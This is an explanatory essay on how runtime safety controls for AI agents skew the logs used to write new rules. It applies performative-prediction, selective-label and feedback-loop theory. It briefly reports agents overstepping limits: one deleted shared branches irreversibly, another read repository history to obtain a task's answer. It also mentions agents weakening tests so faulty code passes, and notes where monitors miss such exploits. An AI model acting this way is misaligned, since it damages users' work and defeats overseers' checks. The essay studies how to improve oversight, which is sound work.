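# How runtime safety controls distort the logs used to improve them

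## How blocking and nudging change what an agent's log records

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. In each round, software sends the model the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and the model replies with a next step. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a paper on how to store records of such work, calls the whole sequence of requests, messages and executed steps a "trajectory". A plainer word is "run". A step that reaches outside the model, such as a terminal command, a database query, a file edit or an email, is a tool call.

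A runtime control is software that checks an agent's actions while the agent works. It is part of the harness, the software layer that turns a bare model into something able to act. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, count permission boundaries and validators among the harness's parts. A runtime control can block a proposed action before it runs, or escalate to a person. It can also nudge the agent by adding a warning or advice to its context (the text the model reads before its next step), which leaves the choice of action to the agent. A typical control, built by Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Guardian Agent Bench*, intercepts every proposed tool call, reads the agent's plan and the call's arguments, and returns a pass, a block or corrective feedback.

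An agent's log, which engineers also call telemetry, is the stored record of its runs. A full log contains the actions the agent proposed, the actions that ran, the control's decisions and the outcomes. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a log that keeps every step, the cost of each tool call and, whenever a rule fires, the rule's name and where in the run it fired. Other logs contain less, because they include only the fields someone chose to keep.

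Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and colleagues may depend on branches on the shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed auto mode, a runtime control for Claude Code, to block a command like this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

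### From log to rule and back

Incidents like this one also lead to new rules. In rule discovery, a person or program reads the log, finds a pattern in what went wrong, then writes and deploys a rule against it. Parts of this process are now automatic. *AIR* (2026) responds to an incident by writing a blocking rule, for instance against plans to copy files from system directories into user folders, and then checks each new plan against that rule before any tool call runs. *AgentGuard* (2026) condenses 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Deng's system uses rules derived from its own log to place corrective text in the agent's next turn, and it stores those interventions in the same log so that the rules can be adjusted later.

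When someone finds rules in an agent's log and puts them into effect, the next log records how the agent behaves under those rules. Before the branch rule existed, the log could contain deleted branches and complaints from colleagues. Afterwards it contains blocked commands and whatever the agent did next. A search for new rules that treats both logs as the same kind of evidence will go wrong, and the direction of the error depends on what the search counts as a failure. Statisticians have studied two related problems. One is performative prediction, where a deployed model changes the data it later receives. The other is selective labels, where an outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the two together.

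### Five changes to the log

When a control blocks an action, the log records the proposal and the refusal but not the prevented outcome, meaning the result the action would have had. Had an agent's command to delete branches run, the log would show which branches disappeared and perhaps a colleague's request the next day to restore one. The branches may all have been unused and the deletion harmless, but the log of a blocked command can't show this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in courts, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial removes the chance to observe whether that person would have reoffended on release. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) filled the gap for agents by branching a simulated environment at the point of decision, forcing each permitted intervention and letting the run continue from there. This is rarely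 possible on a live production server.

A log that records outcomes may still lack the detail needed to judge a blocking control. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a four-step run to which a monitor assigns risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A control with a threshold of 0.94 would stop this run at the third step, too late to prevent harm at the second step but in time to prevent harm at the fourth. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, these two cases look identical. On 300 held-out runs of an agent in a command-line sandbox, Zhao and colleagues could certify that a stopping control would keep the rate of harm at or below 6.4% when the log marked harm step by step. Without those marks, the lowest ceiling they could certify was 15.9%.

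A refusal also doesn't prove that the action was dangerous. When Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the control blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The log records wrong and right blocks the same way, and a blocked action has no later outcome that could distinguish them.

Agents seldom stop when an action is blocked, so the log also records what they do instead. Auto mode returns each denial to the agent with a reason, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In the branch task, it might delete the local copies, archive the old branches, or try another command to remove them from the server. The log then contains an action that the agent took only because of the block. A reader who doesn't connect this action to the blocked one will mistake it for the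 agent's own preference.

What an agent does in place of a blocked action can turn out well or badly. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tracked what happened in runs after a block. When a control named AttriGuard stopped 13 actions that the user had not authorised, the agent then completed an authorised equivalent in 12 of the runs. When it wrongly stopped nine authorised actions, none of the runs recovered the authorised result. The numbers are small and come from 14 tasks, but they show that a log entry reading only "blocked" can be followed by either outcome.

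Treating the block as the end of the run also biases estimates of harm. Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 runs from an agent whose control let everything through to estimate how often harm would occur under two controls that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. When they counted each refusal as the end of the run, they got harm rates of 24.5% and 10.0%. In live runs, the rates were 28.8% and 16.5%. Most of the difference is presumably harm the agent did after a refusal.

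A nudge leaves no visible gap in the log, so its effect is easier to miss. The agent takes every later step with the warning in its context, so the rest of the log records the behavior of a nudged agent. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) therefore defines an intervention's effect to include its consequences for later actions, the state of the environment and later opportunities to intervene.

Those consequences can be large. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, partway through a run, whether the agent would fail. This predictor scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In one version of the experiment, whenever it predicted failure, the software let the agent's latest action stand and appended a warning. On a benchmark of multi-step questions, the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from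 64% to between 35% and 37%. On a simulated household benchmark, the warnings raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

One line of arithmetic covers both results. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

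When an agent seldom fails, a warning can disrupt many successes but prevent only a few failures. Measuring r and d requires running each task both with and without the warning, and a deployed system runs it only one way. If a run with a warning fails, the log can't show whether the warning caused the failure or was unable to prevent it. A search for new rules will count both kinds of failure as the agent's mistakes.

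Just telling an agent about a control can also change a run. When Zhao and colleagues announced the control in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than they had predicted from the logs of runs without the announcement.

Controls also cut runs short. Claude Code halts the agent and brings in a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if it has no way to ask a person. Naik and colleagues allow a set number of retries, then block the call permanently and alert a human. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, ends the run and scores it as unsuccessful once the agent has used up its attempts.

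If the branch clean-up was the first of six chores and the control ended the run there, the log would never show that the agent would have broken the build script in the fifth. The runs that end early are the ones in which the agent kept proposing actions that existing rules forbid, so the log systematically misses failures that tend to come later in such runs. Counting an early stop as an ordinary failure adds another error, because the control imposed that ending. Longer tasks give a control more chances to interfere. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, in a set of 600 runs, the share that a refuse-and-retry control would have left untouched fell from 77% to 57% as they followed the runs out to 40 steps.

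People cannot read everything in a log, so they mostly read what a control or monitor has flagged. Anthropic built its test set of 52 real dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. Its comparison of harm under automatic and manual approval in May and June 2026 likewise used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Selecting sessions this way finds serious cases efficiently, but it is a poor way to find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

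Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a coding agent that looked through a repository's history, which contained the finished answer to its task. A language model acting as judge rated this action a routine step, and identified the problem only after Zhong and colleagues supplied a report describing the exploit. On three benchmarks where some agents exploited loopholes, a reviewer picking actions at random would have needed to read, on average, about 6, 29 and 91 of them to reach the first confirmed case. Finding one in production traffic would take longer, because misbehaviour is presumably rarer there than on a benchmark with a known loophole.

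### Two failures, equally common

Selective reading alone can badly distort a count. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 runs. In 200 of them it deletes a shared branch (failure A), and in another 200 it quietly weakens a test so that faulty code passes (failure B). The control blocks 90% of A and none of B, and it logs every block. Reviewers read a random 2% of the runs in which the control flagged nothing, and they make no errors.

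The control stops 180 attempts at A and lets 20 through. The reviewers read one in fifty unflagged runs, so they can expect to find 0.4 of those 20 attempts and 4 of the 200 cases of B.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it occurs | 200 | 200 |
| Blocked and logged | 180 | 0 |
| Completed | 20 | 200 |
| Completed cases that reviewers expect to find | 0.4 | 4 |
| Known cases in the log | about 180 | about 4 |

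In the log, A therefore outnumbers B by 45 to 1, though the agent is equally prone to both. Someone who counts only completed harm, perhaps because every damaged repository eventually leads to a complaint, finds 20 cases of A and 200 of B, a ratio of 1 to 10.

If failures A and B are equally frequent, a control blocks a fraction b of A cases and no B cases, and reviewers read a fraction s of unflagged runs, the ratio of A to B in the log is (b + (1 − b) × s) / s. If the reviewers read 10% of unflagged runs instead of 2%, the ratio drops to about 9 to 1. It reaches 1 to 1 only when they read every unflagged run. The distortion can also reverse a ranking. At the 2% review rate, if B occurred in 2,000 runs, ten times as often as A, the log would still contain 180 cases of A and 40 of B. Rare failures may be missing from the log by chance. If B occurred in 50 runs, the reviewers would have a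 better than one-in-three chance of finding no cases at the same rate.

The block rate in the example is realistic. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test and caught 83% of the 52 real cases. The review rate and flawless review are both assumptions. If the team knows the review rate, it can correct the counts by weighting, since four cases in a 2% sample represent about 200. But an agent that keeps retrying may be blocked three times in a single run, and a team that counts blocks instead of runs will then overstate A even more.

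### What counts as a failure

Both ratios describe the same 10,000 runs, and neither involves a miscount. They lead to opposite mistakes.

If blocks count as failures, rule discovery leans towards what the control already catches. The 180 blocked deletions vary in the command used, the wording of the request and when the agent tried it, so a program or an engineer has plenty of detail from which to write a finer branch rule, and that is the likely result. B, with four cases, looks like noise. Once the finer rule is live, it blocks and logs more of A, and the next reading of the log leans slightly further towards A. Experiments would have to show how strongly real discovery programs follow this pattern, but logs like this one make it possible. Anthropic tuned the fast filter in auto mode to catch more of the cases in its 52-action test set, which could not include failures that neither employees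 nor later checks had noticed.

A working rule can look unnecessary if the team counts only completed harm. This count is the better guide for choosing the next rule's target, because B now does most of the damage, but it misleads the team about whether to keep the branch rule. Only 20 deletions got through, and there is a two-in-three chance that the reviewers' sample contains none of them. The reviewers would then see a rule that interrupted the agent 180 times over a failure that seems hardly ever to happen. Without the rule, an agent that behaves as before will delete shared branches in 200 of the next 10,000 runs.

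Zhao and colleagues advise operators to record under the most permissive control that is safe, because they can then replay stricter controls on the recorded runs. A log made under a strict control cannot show what would happen under a looser one, which would let the agent continue into situations the log does not cover. More logs of the same kind would therefore not help a team judge whether it can relax the branch rule. The team would need comparable cases in which the deletion went ahead, or fresh runs from saved copies of the repository. Without either, it can only put upper and lower limits on the harm.

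## What theory says about retraining on data a model has shaped

Each round of rule discovery uses a log recorded under the rules derived from the previous log. The theory of performative prediction concerns whether a model retrained in this way ever settles, and whether the resulting model is any good. Its founders had banks, hospitals and traffic forecasts in mind, so its results apply to agents only where its assumptions hold.

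The question of how predictions change what they predict is older than machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so makes itself inaccurate. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies with the forecast without jumps. A plot of outcome against forecast must then meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once.

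### One number, retrained on its own log

Take the simplest possible control, a single number θ (theta), which is the team's estimate of how often the agent fails. The higher the estimate, the more strictly the control acts. Left alone, the agent fails in 10% of runs. Once the team acts on an estimate θ, the log shows a failure rate of

0.10 + e × θ,

where e says how strongly acting on the estimate changes the failures in the log. The team starts at θ = 0. After each log it picks the new estimate with the smallest average squared error on that log. For squared error the best single number is the average, so the new estimate is simply the failure rate the team has just observed.

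The sign of e depends on what the team counts as a failure. If it counts blocks, a stricter control puts more failures in the log and e is positive. If it counts only completed harm, a stricter control prevents some of it and e is negative. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call the first kind of loop self-fulfilling and the second self-negating, and give a hospital example of each. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A prediction that a patient will be readmitted within weeks can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

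| Estimate | e = 0.5 | e = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 log | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After 2 logs | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| After 3 logs | 0.175 | 0.084 |
| After 4 logs | 0.188 | 0.033 |
| After 5 logs | 0.194 | 0.074 |
| Settles at | 0.20 | about 0.056 |

With e = 0.5, the estimate climbs steadily to 20%, but with e = −0.8 it swings up and down by shrinking amounts until it settles near 5.6%. In the second case, a first estimate of 10% makes the team strict, and the rate in the log falls to 2%. The team then relaxes, and the rate rises to 8.4%.

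Both resting points are stable. A team at 0.20 collects another log, finds a failure rate of 20% and has no reason to change anything. A team at 0.056 has no reason to change anything either. Neither team has found the agent's failure rate without a control, which is 0.10.

The resting point is 0.10 / (1 − e), so the two kinds of loop err by very different amounts. For e between −1 and 0, the resting point never falls below half the true rate, although single estimates on the way there can. As e rises towards 1, the resting point has no such limit, and it reaches 100% at e = 0.9. At e = −1, a self-negating loop's estimate alternates forever between 0.10 and 0 instead of settling. These figures depend on the straight-line formula, and a real control's effect would probably level off somewhere.

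A team that knew e could undo the error, since 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) gives 0.10. Logs collected at the resting point contain no information about e, because the estimate no longer moves, but the team could estimate e from the early logs. When the estimate rose from 0 to 0.10, the observed rate rose from 0.10 to 0.15, a slope of 0.5. This works only if nothing else changed between the two logs. A new version of the underlying language model would make the slope unreliable.

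### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general case. Here θ stands for all of a model's adjustable numbers together. Deploying the model produces data with a distribution D(θ), meaning the probability of every possible case and outcome once that model is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

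PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary machine learning holds the data distribution fixed and varies only the model. In the performative risk, both the loss and the data distribution depend on the model's parameters, θ.

Repeated retraining ignores the second appearance. It takes the data produced by the current model θₜ and finds the model that fits them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ).

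Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A stable model can differ from the optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Each symbol measures one link in the loop:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models lie a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the first into the second.
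- β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ (gamma) is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A loss with γ above 0 is strongly convex: it has the shape of a bowl, with one lowest point and no flat floor.

When the model changes, the data shift by up to ε times as much, and that shift changes the slope of the loss by up to β times its own size. The more sharply the loss curves around its minimum, as measured by γ, the less the minimum moves in response. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero.

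In the one-number case β equals γ, so the product is the absolute value of e. With e = 0.5, the remaining distance halves at every step, and the estimate comes within 0.001 of its resting point after eight retrainings. With e = −0.8 it takes nineteen retrainings, or more than a year and a half for a team that revises its rules once a month.

Perdomo and colleagues showed by example that retraining may never settle if the loss is not strongly convex, if its slope can jump as the data change, or if εβ/γ is 1 or more.

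### A stable model can be the worst one

A stable model passes the test that most teams would apply, which is to collect fresh data and look for a model that fits it better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the data at a stable point do not refute the model, and they compare such points to echo chambers. Checking that a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

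In the one-number case, the stable estimate can be far from the estimate with the lowest error. Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. With e = 0.5, the stable estimate of 0.20 has an average squared error of 0.16. An estimate of 0 has the lowest possible error, 0.10, even though the agent then fails in 10% of runs. This is because a low estimate leads to fewer failures in the log, and failing to predict rare failures adds little to the average squared error. With e = −0.8, the best estimate is 0.125, which makes the control just strict enough to prevent all failures. The team therefore predicts a 12.5% failure rate and observes no failures. The squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.052 at the stable point.

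Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning fits the present data better, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. Runtime controls exist to steer, so steering is not a fault in itself. But performative risk measures only prediction error, not harm or useful work. A control that blocked every action would make the log easy to predict, so it could lower performative risk while preventing all useful work.

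Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal one lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this bound can be too loose to be informative. In their example, the data always take the single value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

In an example where β and γ are 1, ε is 0.8, and θ ranges from −1 to 1, εβ/γ is 0.8. This is below 1, so retraining is certain to settle. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually to 0. The performative risk is −0.3 × θ², where lower is better. It rises from −0.3, the best possible value, to −0.19, then −0.12, and eventually to 0, the worst. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but makes the deployed model worse. The limit 2Lε/γ is 1.6,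 but no model in the range is more than 1 away from the stable one. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the loss in performance would be 30 instead of 0.3.

In this example from Miller and colleagues, retraining converges to the worst model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. When ε is below γ/(2β), the stable model is also the optimal one. They built the example to show that this failure is possible, so it is little evidence of how often real systems behave this way. But it does show that convergence alone is not evidence of quality. A rule set may stop changing only because it no longer produces evidence of its own errors.

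### When only accepted cases have outcomes

The theory so far assumes that the team sees the outcome of every case. When a control blocks an action, the team doesn't see what that action would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* extends the theory to cover these missing outcomes. Its running example is a bank that sees every application but learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. The bank scores each applicant and accepts those at or above a threshold.

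The paper begins with a case in which the population never reacts to the model. Applicants have a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would repay. The bank's model is one number θ between 0 and some maximum B. An applicant's score is θ × x, and the bank lends if the score is at least 0. A logistic function turns the score into a predicted chance of repayment, which is 50% for a score of 0.

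If the bank saw everyone's outcome, raising θ would improve its predictions for the 10% and worsen them for the 90%. The best choice would be θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everybody, a poor prediction but the best this model can make. If the bank instead starts from any positive θ, however small, it lends only to applicants with x = +1, and all of them repay. A larger θ always fits those data better, so a single retraining takes θ to B. The resulting error in θ equals the full width of its permitted range.

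With B = 5, the bank predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the 10% and a 0.7% chance for the 90%. Its average loss over all applicants rises from 0.69 to 4.51, but the loss it can observe, which covers only the applicants it accepted, falls almost to zero. If the bank had started at exactly θ = 0, it would have lent to everyone, seen every outcome and stayed at θ = 0.

Much of the error arises because the model is too crude to represent everyone repaying, so the example is a poor guide to how wrong a typical system will be. It does show that selective labels alone can make retraining fail, even when the model has no effect on the behavior it predicts. Similarly, a runtime control can keep blocking a harmless kind of action after every retraining, because the blocked actions never run and so produce no evidence that they are harmless.

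The paper's remedy uses the applications that the bank rejected, whose features it still has. Each rejected applicant's chance of repayment is unknown but must lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, which are 0 and 1 if nothing is known about it. The model's expected loss on that applicant is a linear function of this chance, so it is largest at either l or u. The method counts approximately that larger loss for every rejected applicant and the ordinary loss for every accepted one, then retrains the model to minimize the total.

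In symbols, let Δ be the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults. The worst-case loss is

(loss if the applicant defaults) + log(exp(l × Δ) + exp(u × Δ)).

The logarithm is a smooth substitute for the larger of l × Δ and u × Δ, and exceeds it by at most 0.69. It also keeps the loss strongly convex. In the example above, with limits of 0 and 1, this method gives θ ≈ 0.105. The right answer was 0, and retraining on accepted applicants alone gave B. Treating the rejected applicants' outcomes as unknown removes nearly all of the error in this case.

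For a logistic model, the distance between one worst-case retraining and one retraining with every outcome known is at most

(R / γ) × average of (u − l), counting accepted cases as 0.

R is the largest possible size of an applicant's list of features. The error is therefore small when the bank rejects few people or can estimate their chances precisely. The error can build up over many retrainings, to at most the largest one-step error divided by 1 − εβ/γ. This limit is twice the largest one-step error if εβ/γ is 0.5, and ten times if it is 0.9. The paper proves that the model stays within this distance of the stable model that full information would give, though it may keep changing within that range.

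The limits can be narrowed if similar applicants have similar chances of repayment, because accepted applicants then provide information about rejected ones who resemble them. The paper assumes a constant that caps how much the chance of repayment can change for a given difference between applicants. A bank can't learn this constant from accepted applicants alone, since two populations could have identical accepted applicants and completely different rejected ones. It needs an expert's judgement or a set of applicants accepted at random. In a simulation where the true constant was 0.15, the average upper estimate was 0.457 with 200 random acceptances and 0.207 with 10,000. The estimates were cautious but improved slowly as the sample grew.

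The same lending simulation ran for 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants in each. By the end, the average gap between the limits for rejected applicants had narrowed to 0.08, and the worst-case method had come closer than any of its competitors to the model that full information would give. Two of the competing methods failed in ways directly relevant to rule discovery. Pooling accepted applicants from the last three rounds worked almost exactly as badly as using the last round alone, so a longer history of the same kind of data did not help. A doubly robust estimator, a standard statistical correction that weights each accepted case by its chance of acceptance, also failed badly. It requires every kind of case to have some chance of acceptance, a condition called positivity, which a fixed threshold violates by always rejecting some kinds.

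### When the outcome reflects the last intervention

After a nudge, the log still records an outcome, but that outcome includes the nudge's effect. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in medical risk scores. A hospital trains a first score before anyone acts on it, so the score estimates each patient's risk from their characteristics. Doctors then use it to decide whom to treat. A second score, trained on the next year's outcomes, instead estimates the risk of a patient with those characteristics given that doctors saw the first score and acted on it.

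Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. The first score reflects this, so doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. The second score groups patients by what they were taking at the start of the year, so it greatly underestimates the drug's risk. If the hospital then replaces the first score with the second, doctors will no longer get the warning that led them to take patients off the drug, which is what made it look safe.

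Liley and colleagues follow one type of patient through many updates. Let h(z) be the patient's risk after doctors have acted on a score of z. If the hospital estimates risks perfectly, each update replaces the score z with h(z). They assume that a higher score leads to a stronger intervention and that interventions lower risk, so h falls as z rises. A falling curve crosses the diagonal exactly once, so there is a single fixed point z₀, where h(z₀) = z₀ and the score correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it.

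Updating may never reach the fixed point z₀, depending on h′(z₀), the slope of the curve there. The one-number case with e = −0.8 has such a curve, with a slope of −0.8 everywhere, and its swings die out. If the slope is −1 or steeper, an update overshoots the fixed point by at least as much as the previous score missed it. The scores then tend towards a permanent alternation between two values, unless the first score equals z₀.

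One of their toy examples has h(z) = 1 / (1 + (1 + z)⁸). The first four scores are 0.50, 0.04, 0.43 and 0.06, and in the long run the score alternates between about 0.09 and 0.33, although nothing about the patient has changed. The hospital's estimates are perfect every time, but in every other period it gives the patient too little attention because of its success in the period before.

Even when the scores converge, acting on them may not direct effort to where it does the most good. In another example with two equally common types of patient, acting on the converged score brings the average risk to 42.8%. Directing the same total effort at the higher-risk type alone would bring it to 42.3%. The difference is small, but it occurs even though the score has no estimation error.

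Updating can also make a better method look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated people with two risk factors, one of which an intervention can change, and a true risk that follows a logistic curve. The first score is crude. It is 0.733 for people whose factors add up to more than zero and 0.200 for everyone else. Scores of this kind differ from the true risk by 0.124 on average. A logistic regression, which has the same form as the true risk, would differ by only 0.056 if nobody intervened.

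But people do intervene, and they follow the crude score. In the simulation they lower the changeable factor by 1.4 in the high group and let it rise by 1.8 in the low group, as if moving a fixed amount of care from the low group to the high group. Someone just below the dividing line now has a risk of about 86%, and someone just above it about 20%. No logistic curve can follow such a sudden drop, so the regression misses the new risks by 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.197 with last year's 0.124 would wrongly conclude that the regression was the worse method, and might go back to the crude score. Liley and colleagues advise comparing both methods on the same year's data. They also suggest a hold-out, a random group for whom nobody calculates the score.

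### How well the theory fits agents

The convergence theorem requires that small changes in a model have small effects on the data. A rule set changes by whole rules, so even its smallest change can have a large effect. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the theorem's condition fails. The outcome is 1 whenever the model's estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no model is stable and retraining alternates between estimates of 1 and 0 forever.

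The rule against deleting shared branches could behave the same way. In the earlier example, the agent completed 200 such deletions per 10,000 runs without the rule and 20 with it. A team that enforces the rule only if the last log contained more than 100 completed deletions would find 200 and adopt the rule, find 20 and drop it, then find 200 again. Retraining in smaller steps would not help, because the rule is either on or off unless the team enforces it in a random share of runs.

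Suppose a team chooses from a fixed list of n candidate rules, which allows 2ⁿ possible rule sets. If each rule set always produced the same log, and each log led to the same revision, the team would eventually return to a rule set it had used before. From then on, it would either stay with that rule set or keep cycling through the same series of them. A team that only adds rules can't cycle, so it must settle on one rule set, but it keeps every rule it has adopted, including the useless ones. In practice, logs are noisy and people invent new rules, so neither pattern would be this clean.

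Teams that only add rules avoid one of the errors that Liley and colleagues describe. They compare two ways for a hospital to introduce a new score. It can replace the old score, or it can keep the old score and have people act on that first and then on the new one. If it keeps both, the new score is used under the same conditions in which it was trained. For the same reason, a log made under existing rules shows what still goes wrong with those rules in force, which makes it good evidence about what to add but not about what to remove.

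Strong convexity is also missing. A count of missed failures and wrongful blocks changes in steps, and two different rule sets can easily have the same count. When a language model reads a log and proposes a rule, there may be no written loss at all. Strong convexity matters because Perdomo and colleagues found that a loss with a constant slope can make retraining jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

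*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) relaxed this condition. The loss must be strongly convex in the model's predictions, as squared error is, but need not be convex in the model's parameters. The data must also respond smoothly to the predictions, and any case that can occur under one model must be possible under every other. A monitor that gives each action a risk score could meet these conditions if a higher score made a block more likely but never certain. If the monitor instead blocks every action that scores above a fixed threshold, some kinds of completed action disappear from the log and the conditions fail.

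Mofakhami and colleagues also proposed a simple model of what people do after a rejection, which is closer to how an agent behaves than most models in this literature. A rejected case goes back into the pool, and a fresh random case takes its place. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposed actions are branch deletions, and a control rejects 90% of these and nothing else. The control then rejects 1.8% of all actions. Deletions fall to 2% × (0.10 + 0.018), or about 0.24% of the final actions, and every other kind of action becomes 1.8% more common. The random replacement is the model's weak point, because an agent that can't delete a branch usually tries something related, so the effects of a block will concentrate on a few neighbouring actions.

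The standard theory also assumes that the environment has no memory, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times. But agents work in repositories that keep the results of earlier runs, and some agents keep notes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reviews a variant in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one version, only a fraction of the environment responds at each step and the rest stays the same. A team that reads its log too soon after a rule change would then see a mixture of old and new behaviour.

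Agents are in one respect an easier case than bank customers or patients, because a full log keeps the proposed action even when the control blocks it. In the branch example, a team that counts attempts therefore finds 200 attempted deletions with or without the rule, provided the agent proposes the same actions as before. For that count, e is zero and there is no loop. But a control can also change what an agent proposes. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about its control, far more runs ended in an abort than they had predicted.

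Keeping the proposal also makes the agent's log like the records of the bank that kept its rejected applications, so the error limit for selective labels applies. In the example, blocks affect only 1.8% of runs, so even with no knowledge of the missing outcomes, the average gap between the limits over all runs is only 0.018. An overall estimate of how often the agent causes harm would therefore be fairly reliable. But the decision whether to keep the branch rule depends only on the 200 attempted deletions, and the control blocked 90% of those. If 10 of the 20 completed deletions did damage, the share of all 200 that would have done damage is anywhere between 5% and 95%. Reviewers could narrow this range by checking whether the blocked commands targeted branches with unmerged work, whereas a bank has no similar check for a rejected applicant.

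The theory doesn't give the size of the effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has measured how real data respond to a series of deployed models. Most experiments take a fixed real data set and add an assumed reaction, as the lending simulation did. They also point out that data from a single deployed model lack coverage. If a control always makes the same decision about a given kind of action, the log never shows that action under the other decision. To estimate e for an agent, a team needs logs of comparable tasks under at least two different sets of rules, because a log from one set, however long, gives only one point on the line and can't determine its slope.

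## Predictive policing and the search for crime where it was found before

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where police patrol next. Police add the crimes they find to those records, so each choice of where to patrol affects the data used to make the next one. PredPol, one of the best-known systems, divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side. It uses mathematics from earthquake forecasting. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in its box, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

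### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of A balls is therefore both A's share of the crimes found so far and the chance that the next patrol goes to A.

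Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and every patrol finds a crime. (A lower crime rate only slows things down, because the urn stays the same on days without a find.) One possible run begins like this:

| Day | A balls | B balls | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | B |
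| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A |

A streak like this is common. In half of all runs, the first three patrols go to the same district, compared with a quarter if a fair coin toss chose the district each morning.

Ensign and colleagues wanted each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the mix of balls in the urn settles down, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up, but the split it settles on is random. That split follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

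A longer history makes the result less random but preserves any error in that history. Suppose the urn starts with 60 A balls and 40 B balls because police used to patrol A more often. A will end up with about 60% of the patrols, give or take 5 percentage points, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. Crimes found later don't correct the split, because they are found in proportion to the patrols.

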